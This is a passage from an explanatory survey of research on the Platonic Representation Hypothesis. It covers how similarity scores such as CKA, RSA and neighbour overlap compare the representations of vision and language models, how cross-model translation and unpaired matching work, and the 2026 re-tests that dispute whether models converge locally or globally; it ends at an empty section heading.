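With straight-line distances, rotating, reflecting, shifting or evenly enlarging a model's whole map changes none of the three scores. Rank-based RSA also stays the same under any change that keeps all the pairwise distances in the same order. Neighbour overlap stays the same as long as each item keeps the same *k* neighbours, whatever happens further away. If every cat's ten nearest neighbours are other cats, neighbour overlap at *k* = 10 does not depend on whether the cats as a group lie near the dogs or near the aeroplanes. It is therefore a good test of whether two models would confuse the same things, but a poor test of whether they divide the world into the same broad categories.

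A score also means little unless we know what chance would produce. If we shuffled the labels on model B's three items, neighbour overlap and linear CKA would still average 0.5, and rank-based RSA would average 0. Calibration corrects a score for the value that randomly paired items would give. For neighbour overlap, this value is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is small when there are many items. For CKA, it also depends on how many independent directions the items vary in.

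### The experiments behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap in two experiments in 2024, and most later work starts from their results. The first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with *k* = 10. To measure how capable each model was, they counted how many of 19 image classification tasks it could do at least 80% as well as the best model. Models that could do more of the tasks had more similar neighbours, while the weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

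Many of the weak models may have disagreed partly because their training images had little in common, and not only because they were less capable. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks of one design, trained by one method on 49 different image collections, some of them synthetic.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models. A language model cannot process images, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models were trained to name objects, others to fill in hidden parts of images, and one group (CLIP) to match images with captions.

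Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was about 0.16, whereas random pairing would give about 0.01. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. Larger re-tests in 2026 calibrated the scores.

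Other results fit the idea that models agree more when their inputs share more information. Vision and language models agreed more when the captions were longer and more detailed. CLIP, which was trained on captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but this agreement fell after further training to name objects. Language models that agreed more with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

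The trend depended on several choices. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They averaged a language model's representations over all the words of a caption, because using only the last word gave no strong signal. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind, and larger neighbourhoods gave a less consistent trend than small ones. They defend the focus on near neighbours by saying that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. This is sensible, but it is a choice about which differences count, and the clearest evidence for convergence depends on it.

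Huh and colleagues attribute the trend to the three pressures described earlier: many tasks, model capacity and a preference for simplicity. They argue that each training example, like each task, rules out some representations, and that two models too small to express the best representation may settle on different approximations of it. Training favours simple fits partly because engineers penalise large weights and partly because networks tend towards simple fits even without a penalty. Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with model size. The experiments cannot separate these causes because larger models also tend to have more training data and greater capability.

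"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also lists reasons why convergence might be limited or misleading. Perhaps no description can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Robotics has no standard way of representing the world yet. A system with one narrow purpose may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Developers often want AI to resemble people, and they favour designs that suit available computer chips, so models might converge even if quite different kinds of intelligence were possible.

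That last point limits what any comparison of existing models can show. Agreement across the 78 vision models is evidence that similarity structures converge within the narrow range of learners that people have built. In the second experiment, the two sides received different kinds of input, which makes shared senses a less likely explanation. But people chose the Wikipedia images and wrote the captions, so Ramidi and Scharp's explanation that models agree because people made the data could also apply. A similarity score cannot show whether models agree for this reason or because the world itself determines which things are alike.

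### Translating between models

A second way to compare models is to test whether one can use the other's representations. Huh and colleagues trace this approach to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who in 2015 joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another with a small trainable layer. If the combined network still works well, the representations at the join are compatible. This "model stitching" worked between a network trained on pictures of objects and one trained on pictures of places, and it worked better in early layers than in late ones. Later researchers stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, and by 2022 a single linear layer was enough to connect a vision model to a language model so that the language model could caption images.

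Stitching tests for shared information more than for shared similarity. Doubling one axis of the earlier animal map made the whale more similar to the tuna than to the cow, and linear CKA between the original and doubled maps is 0.91. A trained linear layer could undo the doubling exactly, so the two maps are equivalent under stitching.

A 2022 method called relative representations depends on similarity more directly. It describes each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, as you might locate a town by its distances from several cities. If these similarities are the same in two models, their descriptions match without any trained layer between the models. Luca Moschella and colleagues used this method to combine an encoder for one language with a decoder for another. However, it still requires reference items that are known to correspond.

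Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed this requirement. They trained their system, vec2vec, on the output of two text encoders, which turn each passage into a list of numbers. Each encoder processed a million passages, with no passage in common. The system learns to translate the first encoder's lists so that another network cannot distinguish them from the second encoder's own. It must also preserve the similarities between passages and recover the original list when it translates back.

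To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated the representation of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other encoder was the same passage. They did this in 20 directions among five encoders. In six directions, all between encoders built on the same base network, the raw lists already matched at least 99% of the time, which left little room for improvement. In the other 14, the raw lists did no better than guessing, and translation found the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. In one of these 14 directions, they also tried removing the requirement to preserve similarities, and accuracy fell to zero.

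Translation was much less reliable on other kinds of text. Across the same 14 directions, accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% for translations to and from CLIP's text representations, which were shaped partly by image data. In one direction, cutting one encoder's training passages from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting them to 10,000 lowered it to 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

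*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar results with a much simpler method. The method sorts each encoder's passages into about 20 clusters, matches clusters between encoders by how similar each is to the others in its own space, and then repeatedly improves a linear map between the two spaces. The map is close to a rotation, so it can change distances only slightly. With 60,000 passages and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the method found the right passage 96% to 100% of the time. In the rare cases when it did worse, accuracy was still around 90%.

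Because the map can hardly stretch anything, this is better evidence of a shared similarity structure than stitching is. But the two structures were not identical. After translation, the average cosine similarity between a passage's representation and its true counterpart was only about 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Dar notes that the method understates the similarity by removing each space's average first. The right passage can still be found among thousands at this level of similarity, because it only has to be closer than the others.

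Jha and colleagues propose that such translation is possible between networks with the same objective and type of input, which they call the "strong" Platonic Representation Hypothesis. All five encoders had learned to represent English passages by meaning, so we can't infer much from their agreement about a learner with other senses or goals.

### Matching images to words without examples

Matching images to text without known pairs removes one of those shared conditions. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, began with ten classes such as "cat" and "aeroplane". For each class, they averaged a vision model's representations of many pictures and, separately, a language model's representations of several phrases. Then they hid which picture class went with which word and searched all 3,628,800 possible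 matchings for the one that best preserved the distances between classes. Most of the vision models matched more than the 10% of classes expected by chance. The best, DINOv2, which had trained on images without labels, matched 80% of the classes in one image collection and 100% in another.

The matching became less accurate with more classes. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues chose sets of classes that the two models arranged similarly, and matching was often accurate for sets of fewer than 40. They needed the true pairs to choose these sets, so the result shows that such sets exist, not that an arbitrary list of 30 classes would match. They suggest that abstract concepts such as freedom of speech are very unlikely to match, because such concepts appear in only one type of data. Symmetry is another obstacle, because if cats, dogs and horses were equally far apart in both models,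 all six ways of matching them would fit perfectly.

In one of their checks, they started with correctly paired images and captions and shuffled more and more of the pairs. The agreement score fell steadily, both for trained networks and for untrained networks with random weights. Some agreement between images and text apparently comes from the inputs, so a score higher than the one for shuffled pairs does not by itself show that training produced the agreement.

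In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched individual images and captions rather than classes. They took the images from one half of a captioned photograph collection and the captions from the other, so no image had its own caption in the data. Their method, GeoWarP, clusters the images and the captions separately, matches the clusters by CKA and then alternates between pairing items and adjusting a rotation. They measured error as the share of candidates that rank above the correct match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The average error over 21 pairs of models was 0.154, which means that about 154 of 1,000 captions would rank above the correct one. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, fewer than one caption in 1,000 would rank above the correct one.

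The matches had the right type of scene and broad kind of object, but often the wrong details. Schnaus and colleagues also found that the image and text representations agreed more consistently about broad clusters than about close neighbours. Huh and colleagues had seen the clearest trend among close neighbours, but they measured how agreement changes with capability, not where it is greatest. When the captions and photographs came from different collections, the average error rose to 0.236, but most pairs of models aligned about as well as before. The rise came mainly from one way of extracting text representations, which did similarly badly when both the captions and the photographs came from the other collection. The method can therefore work with captions and photographs from different sources.

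Part of the remaining error came from the search, not the models. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran GeoWarP on seven vision encoders and three text encoders. In 68 of 105 runs, the error exceeded 0.05, which they counted as a failure. They then combined all the vision encoders into one space and all the text encoders into another, and fitted a single rotation between the two. None of the 105 cases failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010, compared with 0.004 for a rotation fitted to true pairs.

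The combined spaces also had a higher CKA with each other (0.73) than any single vision encoder had with any single text encoder (0.48 to 0.68). One explanation is that each encoder adds its own quirks to a structure that many of them share, and pooling averages the quirks out. But encoders trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images agreed poorly with the rest, and adding them to a larger pool could make the matching collapse unless Yin and colleagues gave them less weight.

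The method failed on radiology images and their captions, and on molecules and their descriptions, where its errors were about 0.5, the same as guessing. Rotations fitted to true pairs had much lower errors (0.15 for radiology and 0.06 for molecules), so the two sides did have something in common. But the unpaired search scored wrong matchings higher than the right ones, so a better search would not have helped, because the similarities alone were not enough to identify the right matching. Vec2vec also did little better than guessing between images and text, although it works well between text encoders.

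Schnaus and colleagues found a general pattern behind such failures. Across seven scientific fields, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in how well two sets of representations could be matched. But calculating CKA requires knowing which items correspond, so researchers cannot use it to judge in advance whether an unpaired match is trustworthy. Yin and colleagues instead check whether different pairs of encoders support the same matches. This check separated good maps from bad ones well on photographs, but the cut-off that worked there was too strict for another collection.

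A successful match without example pairs is harder to dismiss than a high similarity score, because the procedure uses no information about which items belong together. It would fail if the two structures had nothing in common, so success is good evidence that learners with different inputs can arrive at the same broad similarities. *DuoJEPA (2026)* also supports this, reporting that a rotation relates two separately trained spaces for different types of data almost as well as any linear map does. For photographs and captions, though, both models may have learned people's way of dividing up a scene.

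Data that nobody wrote are more informative about mind-independent similarity. Schnaus and colleagues matched blood cells across laboratory measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility, with an average error of 0.089. No human description connects the two measurements, so the similarities among the cells probably come from biology. However, people still chose the instruments and the type of cell. The result also concerns only how cells resemble one another and doesn't show whether a capable AI would sort them the way biologists do.

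### Matching individual features

Two models can have the same distances between items even if their individual neurons respond to different things, just as two maps of a city can show the same distances even if one has north at the top and the other has north-east. Some researchers therefore look for individual neurons that respond to the same things in different networks.

*Rosetta Neurons (2023)* searched for matching neurons in eight vision models, some of which classify images while others generate them. It compared each neuron in a generator with each neuron in another model by correlating their activity at every position in 1,600 generated images. It kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. It typically found about 50 shared concepts, including noses, outlines and the colour red. The paper concludes that certain visual concepts are inherent in the natural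 world. That goes further than the evidence, because six of the models were trained on the same collection of photographs, ImageNet, and peculiarities of that collection could also produce shared neurons.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, repeated the search in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match. Because even unrelated neurons have a best match, they also ran the procedure on untrained networks. They found few pairs there and no steady increase with size, so training does produce matching neurons.

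Larger models had more matching neurons but a smaller proportion of them. The number of matches grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so the proportion falls to about a fifth. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features mostly don't share neurons, and these features recur across networks. The rest share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. In keeping with this, the matching neurons in larger models responded to narrower and more coherent sets of inputs.

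Given this result, whether models become more alike as they grow depends on whether we measure the number of shared neurons or their proportion of the total. The less useful features may still be the same across networks, because two networks could mix the same features differently, and comparing neurons one at a time would miss the agreement.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo the mixing by rewriting a representation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but matching them across models is difficult. Crosscoders, for example, learn a single dictionary for several models by adding together each model's contribution. Dhimoila and colleagues found that when they used each contribution separately, the features did not match and could not be used to translate from one model to another. Some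 of the apparent sharing in a common dictionary can therefore come from the way the crosscoder combines its inputs.

Dhimoila and colleagues got better results by training a separate dictionary for each model and penalising disagreement on paired items. To check the matches, they showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model and asked which of two other sets came from the matching feature. The odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features with poor ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features trained without alignment. People could therefore recognise many of the matches as the same concept. But the training had rewarded the dictionaries for matching, so the results show that the two models' information can be divided into shared concepts, not that either model divides it that way on its own.

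## The 2026 re-tests of convergence between models

Huh and colleagues based their 2024 case for convergence on 1,024 captioned images, ten neighbours per item and the best-matching layers of each pair of models. In 2026, several groups varied these choices. They often used the same images and many of the same models, so they mostly disagree about what the scores mean.

### How size alone can raise a score

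In February 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common.

Part of the effect comes from width, the length of the list of numbers that a layer produces. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated items can lie at nearly right angles to one another, so their dot products are close to zero, while each item's dot product with itself stays large. The table of dot products then has large numbers down its diagonal and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables look alike however the items are paired, so CKA gives them a high score. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance level of CKA grows with the width divided by the number of items, a ratio that ran from 0.19 to 8 in their data. Width does not affect the chance level of neighbour overlap.

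Depth separately raises scores when researchers report only the best-matching layers, as Huh and colleagues did, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores produced by chance will usually exceed the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects at once:

1. Compute the score to be reported, such as the highest over all pairs of layers.
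2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their tests on artificial data) and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Set the calibrated score to (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or to 0 if the score is below the threshold.

Suppose a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.30, while a pair of large models has a CKA of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.65. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.43, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

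They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families that Huh and colleagues had used. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that different models give an item similar neighbours but not similar distances to them. Video models gave similar results.

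Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods. Landau and Keren cite the result as a warning that the Platonic hypothesis may rest on spurious correlations rather than genuine representation. Gröger and colleagues say, more mildly, that their version "refines rather than refutes" the original. A correlation of 0.45 also falls well short of proving that global agreement has stopped growing.

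Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, dispute the explanation of the width effect. They argue that real representations are far from random. In the 30 sets of representations they examined, features extracted from the raw lists came closer to right angles as width increased, but the lists themselves did not. Wider networks may therefore have more room to keep different attributes from interfering with one another, in which case some of the extra agreement is genuine. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but it weakens the correction less, because the correction shuffles the real representations and does not assume that they are random.

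### What happens with more items

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues kept the neighbour-overlap score but changed the number of items. Among only 1,024 images from Wikipedia, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so a vision model and a language model will both pick it. Among millions of images, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are reasonable.

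For one vision model (DINOv2) and one language model (OpenLLaMA), overlap at *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At *k* = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets, so adding items does not destroy agreement in general. Overlap between language models and video or audio models showed the same decline in searches among 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound clips.

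The score hardly changed when *k* grew with the collection so that each item always had 1% of the others as neighbours, about the same share as ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' study was really agreement about broad categories, and that it would disappear at a finer scale. An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items is still thousands of times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance shows only that the models have something in common.

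Koepke and colleagues then looked for the point at which agreement stops, using ImageNet photographs in 1,000 labelled classes and machine-written captions of up to 500 words. They used the agreement between two good vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA, because a few broad directions of variation dominate CKA, while RSA depends on the order of all the distances. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions in each representation, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. Each model's own finer structure was consistent, and models of the same type agreed about it, so the rest was not noise.

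Missing information in the captions explains part of the gap. Longer captions raised agreement, but only up to about 100–250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the two types of model to animals living in different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular species perceives it.

In their RSA results, however, vision and language models came about as close to the ceiling on differences within a class as on differences between classes. Within single classes, such as photographs of one breed of dog, RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling. Between class averages it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the vision models that agreed least. The evidence for disagreement at fine scales therefore comes more from the neighbour counts than from RSA.

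Koepke and colleagues also questioned the assumption that each image has exactly one caption. When they gave each image up to 11 captions, or each caption up to 12 images, neighbour overlap fell even when they counted any caption or image from the right source as a match. They attribute the fall to the score, which cannot distinguish disagreement from a difference in how densely the two collections are packed.

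### Do newer language models continue the trend?

Huh and colleagues predicted that language models would agree more with vision models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models. They extended the original trend lines to models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest in the 2024 study, on at least one benchmark. On science questions, general knowledge, logic and school mathematics, the lines predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than their average would have (*R*² ran from −1.75 to −0.58, where 0 is as accurate as the average). Agreement seemed to have levelled off. It also levelled off with larger versions of the vision model, and when the comparison was limited to language models with no training after pretraining.

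The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, two benchmarks closer to what language models learn in pretraining, with *R*² values of 0.30 and 0.49. Recent models have little room left to improve on these benchmarks, so the higher *R*² values may be weak evidence about large differences in capability.

In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions were at fault. The Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of the picture. Herbst and colleagues measured how well 21 language models agreed with the vision model DINOv3 on several collections, and correlated that agreement with the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

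| Captions | Correlation of agreement with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| DOCCI: long, careful descriptions by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |
| WIT: Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| CC3M: short synthetic captions | 0.26 |

Shortening the captions did not remove the correlation, so length alone does not explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues attribute it to how clean and informative the captions are. Agreement correlated with scores on the ARC science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They suggest this is because knowledge of the world overlaps with what pictures show, while skill at arithmetic mostly does not.

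This is good evidence that the trend did not end with the models of 2024. But the 21 models include old and weak ones, and a correlation across the whole set can be positive even if the strongest models have levelled off. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result concerns the same broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept.

### Links and distances

By September, the dispute seemed to be about whether models agree locally or globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the usual scores also differ in another way. Neighbour overlap compares only which items are neighbours and ignores the distances between them. CKA covers the whole collection but also depends on how large the similarities are. If agreement remains after calibration when measured by neighbour overlap but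 not by CKA, either difference could be the reason.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances, and they built one from minimum spanning trees. To construct such a tree, start with every item on its own and go through the possible links from shortest to longest. Add a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate, and stop when everything is connected. A tree for *n* items always has *n* − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common:

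tree overlap = (number of shared links) / (*n* − 1).

Suppose a model places a whale near a dolphin and a cow near a horse, with a wide gap between the pairs. Its tree links whale to dolphin and cow to horse, then joins the two pairs by the shortest link between them, from dolphin to cow. A second model has the same two pairs, but the shortest link between them is from whale to cow. The trees share two of their three links, so the overlap is 2/3.

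You et al. calculated tree overlap for 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, every pair agreed more than expected by chance, and larger models generally agreed more. The pairs ranked in nearly the same order on tree overlap as on neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968).

They then made both scores depend on distance. After putting the two models on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

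exp(−|log(length in A) − log(length in B)| / *τ*),

where a smaller *τ* demands closer agreement. A link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other has a weight of 0.91 when *τ* is 1, 0.39 when *τ* is 0.1 and almost nothing when *τ* is 0.01.

| Tolerance *τ* | Neighbour agreement retained | Tree agreement retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

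Both scores fell at nearly the same rate, and the tendency for larger models to agree more grew weaker as the tolerance tightened. You and colleagues conclude that the contrast between links and distances matters more than that between local and global. The local and global results differed clearly only under even stricter tests. When *τ* was 0.001, all the pairs still beat chance on neighbours, but only 85.3% did on trees. When *τ* was 0.0001, the shares were 89.7% and 40.2%. The pattern was the same with a distance measure that allows for curvature in the data, and with 143 pairs of video and language models.

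The disagreement may be smaller than it looks in the lower rows of the table. Mismatches of around 10% would produce losses of roughly this size, and few measurements of any kind agree to within 1%. But distances in a space with many dimensions tend to be similar, so a 10% mismatch can be a large part of the difference between a near item and a far one.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why links might agree when distances do not. In their model, each item has a short list of attributes, and a network represents the item by adding up one direction for each attribute. All networks use the same lists, but they give the attributes different strengths and add different errors. Two items that share many attributes will therefore be close together in any good network, but the exact distance between them will vary.

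Their experiments fit this account. They used sparse autoencoders to extract a few active features per item, and neighbour overlap was usually higher for these features than for the original representations, especially between images and text. Models trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which usually agree poorly with others, largely caught up. Subtracting each model's average representation also raised agreement for every pair of models. In language models, agreement was lower for rare words than for common ones, and the drop was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error is.

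The problem behind the ugly duckling theorem also applies to this account. Counting shared attributes gives different degrees of similarity only because the list of attributes is short, and the model assumes that every network has the same list but leaves the list's origin unexplained. The result for common words suggests that the list comes partly from human attention, since a word is common because people often write about the thing it names.

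### Ranking the tests by strength

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued in October that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they use tests of different strength. If two models pass a test exactly, they also pass every weaker one. Setting aside ties, the main tests run from strongest to weakest as follows:

1. All distances are equal.
2. All distances are equal after rescaling one model, which gives a CKA of 1.
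3. The distances come in the same order.
4. Each item ranks the others in the same order.
5. Each item has the same *k* nearest neighbours.

Two models that pass test 3 also have matching spanning trees, but matching trees and matching neighbours do not guarantee each other. The idealised learners in Huh and colleagues' derivation pass test 1, but the paper's experiments mostly used test 5. The two earlier models, with items at 0, 1 and 3 in one and at 0, 1 and 9 in the other, pass the weaker tests and fail the stronger ones. Their distances come in the same order, but their CKA is 0.95.

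Shi and colleagues applied this idea to each study in turn. They showed that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from every item to its nearest neighbour. In the four-animal example, these are the two links that the trees share. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, such links made up about 88% of the shared tree links, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap at *k* = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these links matched more often in larger models. You and colleagues were therefore right that some agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours, but their evidence that agreement grows with model size comes largely from links between nearest neighbours.

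Shi and colleagues re-examined the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported. They note that the test becomes finer as items are added, because ten neighbours then cover a smaller region. They repeated the experiment with between 256 and 16,384 captioned photographs. Median overlap between vision and language models at *k* = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, about a tenth of its starting value, while the overlap expected by chance would have fallen to a sixty-fourth. Overlap fell more slowly between pairs of vision models, and hardly at all between versions of one language model trained from different random starts. When the number of neighbours was a fixed share of the number of items, scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 differed by no more than 4%.

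So we should not directly compare scores at a fixed *k* across collections of different sizes. But a finer test cannot create disagreement where there is none, since identical models would score 1 at any size. The fall in scores still shows that vision and language models disagree about which items are most similar, as Koepke and colleagues said.

The criticism of calibration is more serious. Shi and colleagues give the chance level of linear CKA exactly:

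√(effective dimension of A × effective dimension of B) / (*n* − 1).

Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the items vary, and it need not increase with width. It also differs between layers, so the layer with the highest chance level may not be the one with the most real agreement. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.50 in one layer, where chance is 0.10, and 0.45 in another, where chance is 0.40. In a larger model, the first layer's CKA rises to 0.60 and its chance level stays at 0.10, while the second layer's CKA rises to 0.58 and its chance level to 0.55. If we calibrate the maximum CKA across layers, and the threshold is close to the highest chance level, the score falls from (0.50 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.17 to (0.60 − 0.55)/0.45 = 0.11, even though agreement in the first layer has increased.

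The measured thresholds did follow the highest chance level. Calibration affected four families of language models very differently. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
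| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The correction may have removed a real trend, but their evidence for this is mixed. They had only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a firm conclusion. For LLaMA-1, calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which they had not expected.

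They also tested the effect of clipping extreme values, which Huh and colleagues had done before comparing representations. Without clipping, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Even the result that had survived every calibration can therefore depend on how researchers prepare the data.

### Why separate training runs might disagree about distance

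Shi and colleagues also proved two theorems about when separately trained models will pass each test. One concerns the training procedure of a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it, using only multiplication and addition. Suppose it multiplies one coordinate by *a* to encode it and by *w* to decode it. Reconstruction is perfect whenever *a* × *w* = 1, so 2 and 1/2 fit any amount of data as well as 1 and 1 do.

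The starting weights determine which of these solutions the network reaches, because training in very small steps never changes *a*² − *w*². If this difference starts at 3.75, the network ends with *a* = 2 and *w* = 1/2, since 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. If it starts at 0, both end at 1. With several coordinates, some may end up more stretched than others, which changes the similarities, as it did on the animal map. Two runs from different random starts can therefore produce different similarities for reasons unrelated to the world. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this freedom because *a*² + *w*² is smallest when both are 1.

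In simulations without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely enough on neighbours, distances or CKA, whatever the number of training examples. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples.

The other theorem concerns the objective. It compares two kinds of contrastive learning, called InfoNCE and spectral, in a simplified world with finitely many items. Given enough data, both learners put all the distances in the same order, but the spectral learner compresses the long ones. If *D* is a squared distance for the InfoNCE learner, the spectral learner's is

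2(1 − *e*^(−*D*/2*t*)),

where *t* is a setting called the temperature. When *t* is 1/2, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Neighbours and spanning trees match exactly, while CKA stays below 1. In simulations, 94 of 96 pairs agreed on the order of all distances among eight items, but only after about 17 billion training examples.

The differences between trained networks go beyond this. If they didn't, most of the 2026 dispute would disappear, because everyone would be measuring the same order of similarity on different scales. Shi and colleagues trained networks on 500,000 small images with the two objectives, and all 64 pairs differed even in which images were neighbours. Applying the best order-preserving curve to the distances removed a median of 15% of the mismatch left after rescaling and shifting, whereas the theorem implies it would remove all of it. Pretrained vision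 and language models also order some distances differently, since such a curve explained a median of only 0.04% more of the mismatch between them at one of the two depths tested and 0.12% more at the other.

The predictions about training procedure were more accurate, but not all of them were right. As predicted, all 96 pairs of image networks trained with weight decay agreed on both neighbours and distances. But networks trained without it on 250,000 images also agreed on neighbours in all 96 pairs, which Shi and colleagues had predicted would not happen reliably. Small starting weights helped less than predicted when training used momentum, a standard method that carries part of each adjustment over to the next.

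### Later evidence of global agreement

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, November 2026) compared how representations affect a model's output. For each word, Murphy and Brostow found the direction in a layer along which a small push most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then compared the arrangement of these directions across 23 language models from five families. They used a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. In late layers, it averaged 0.78 between families, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The final-layer vectors for the words alone gave 0.64. Within a family, agreement increased with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

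A single rotation, fitted on 6,000 words, could map the directions for other words from one language model to another. Adding a rotated direction to the second model changed its predictions in much the same pattern as adding its own direction for that word. The correlation between the two patterns was 92% of what the best linear map achieved. So global agreement can be strong, and survive a correction for chance, when both models learn from text.

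The agreement was much weaker between language models and image classifiers never trained on text. A direction from a language model raised the classifier's score for the right object, but only 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related objects, so most of what carried over was the broad category. Vision models trained without labels did not align with language models in this way at all. Murphy and Brostow think the method needs a model trained to produce meaningful outputs, such as words or classes. People chose those outputs, so the agreement is hard to attribute to the visual world alone.

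*The Platonic Brain* (2026) found that models trained on EEG, electrical recordings from the scalp, agreed with vision and language models more than chance would predict in nearly every comparison, but the excess did not increase with model size. EEG models that did better on a decoding test tended to have a higher CKA with language models, while neighbour overlap showed no consistent pattern. This is the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for images and text, and it also complicates the idea that only local agreement grows.

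### What all sides accept

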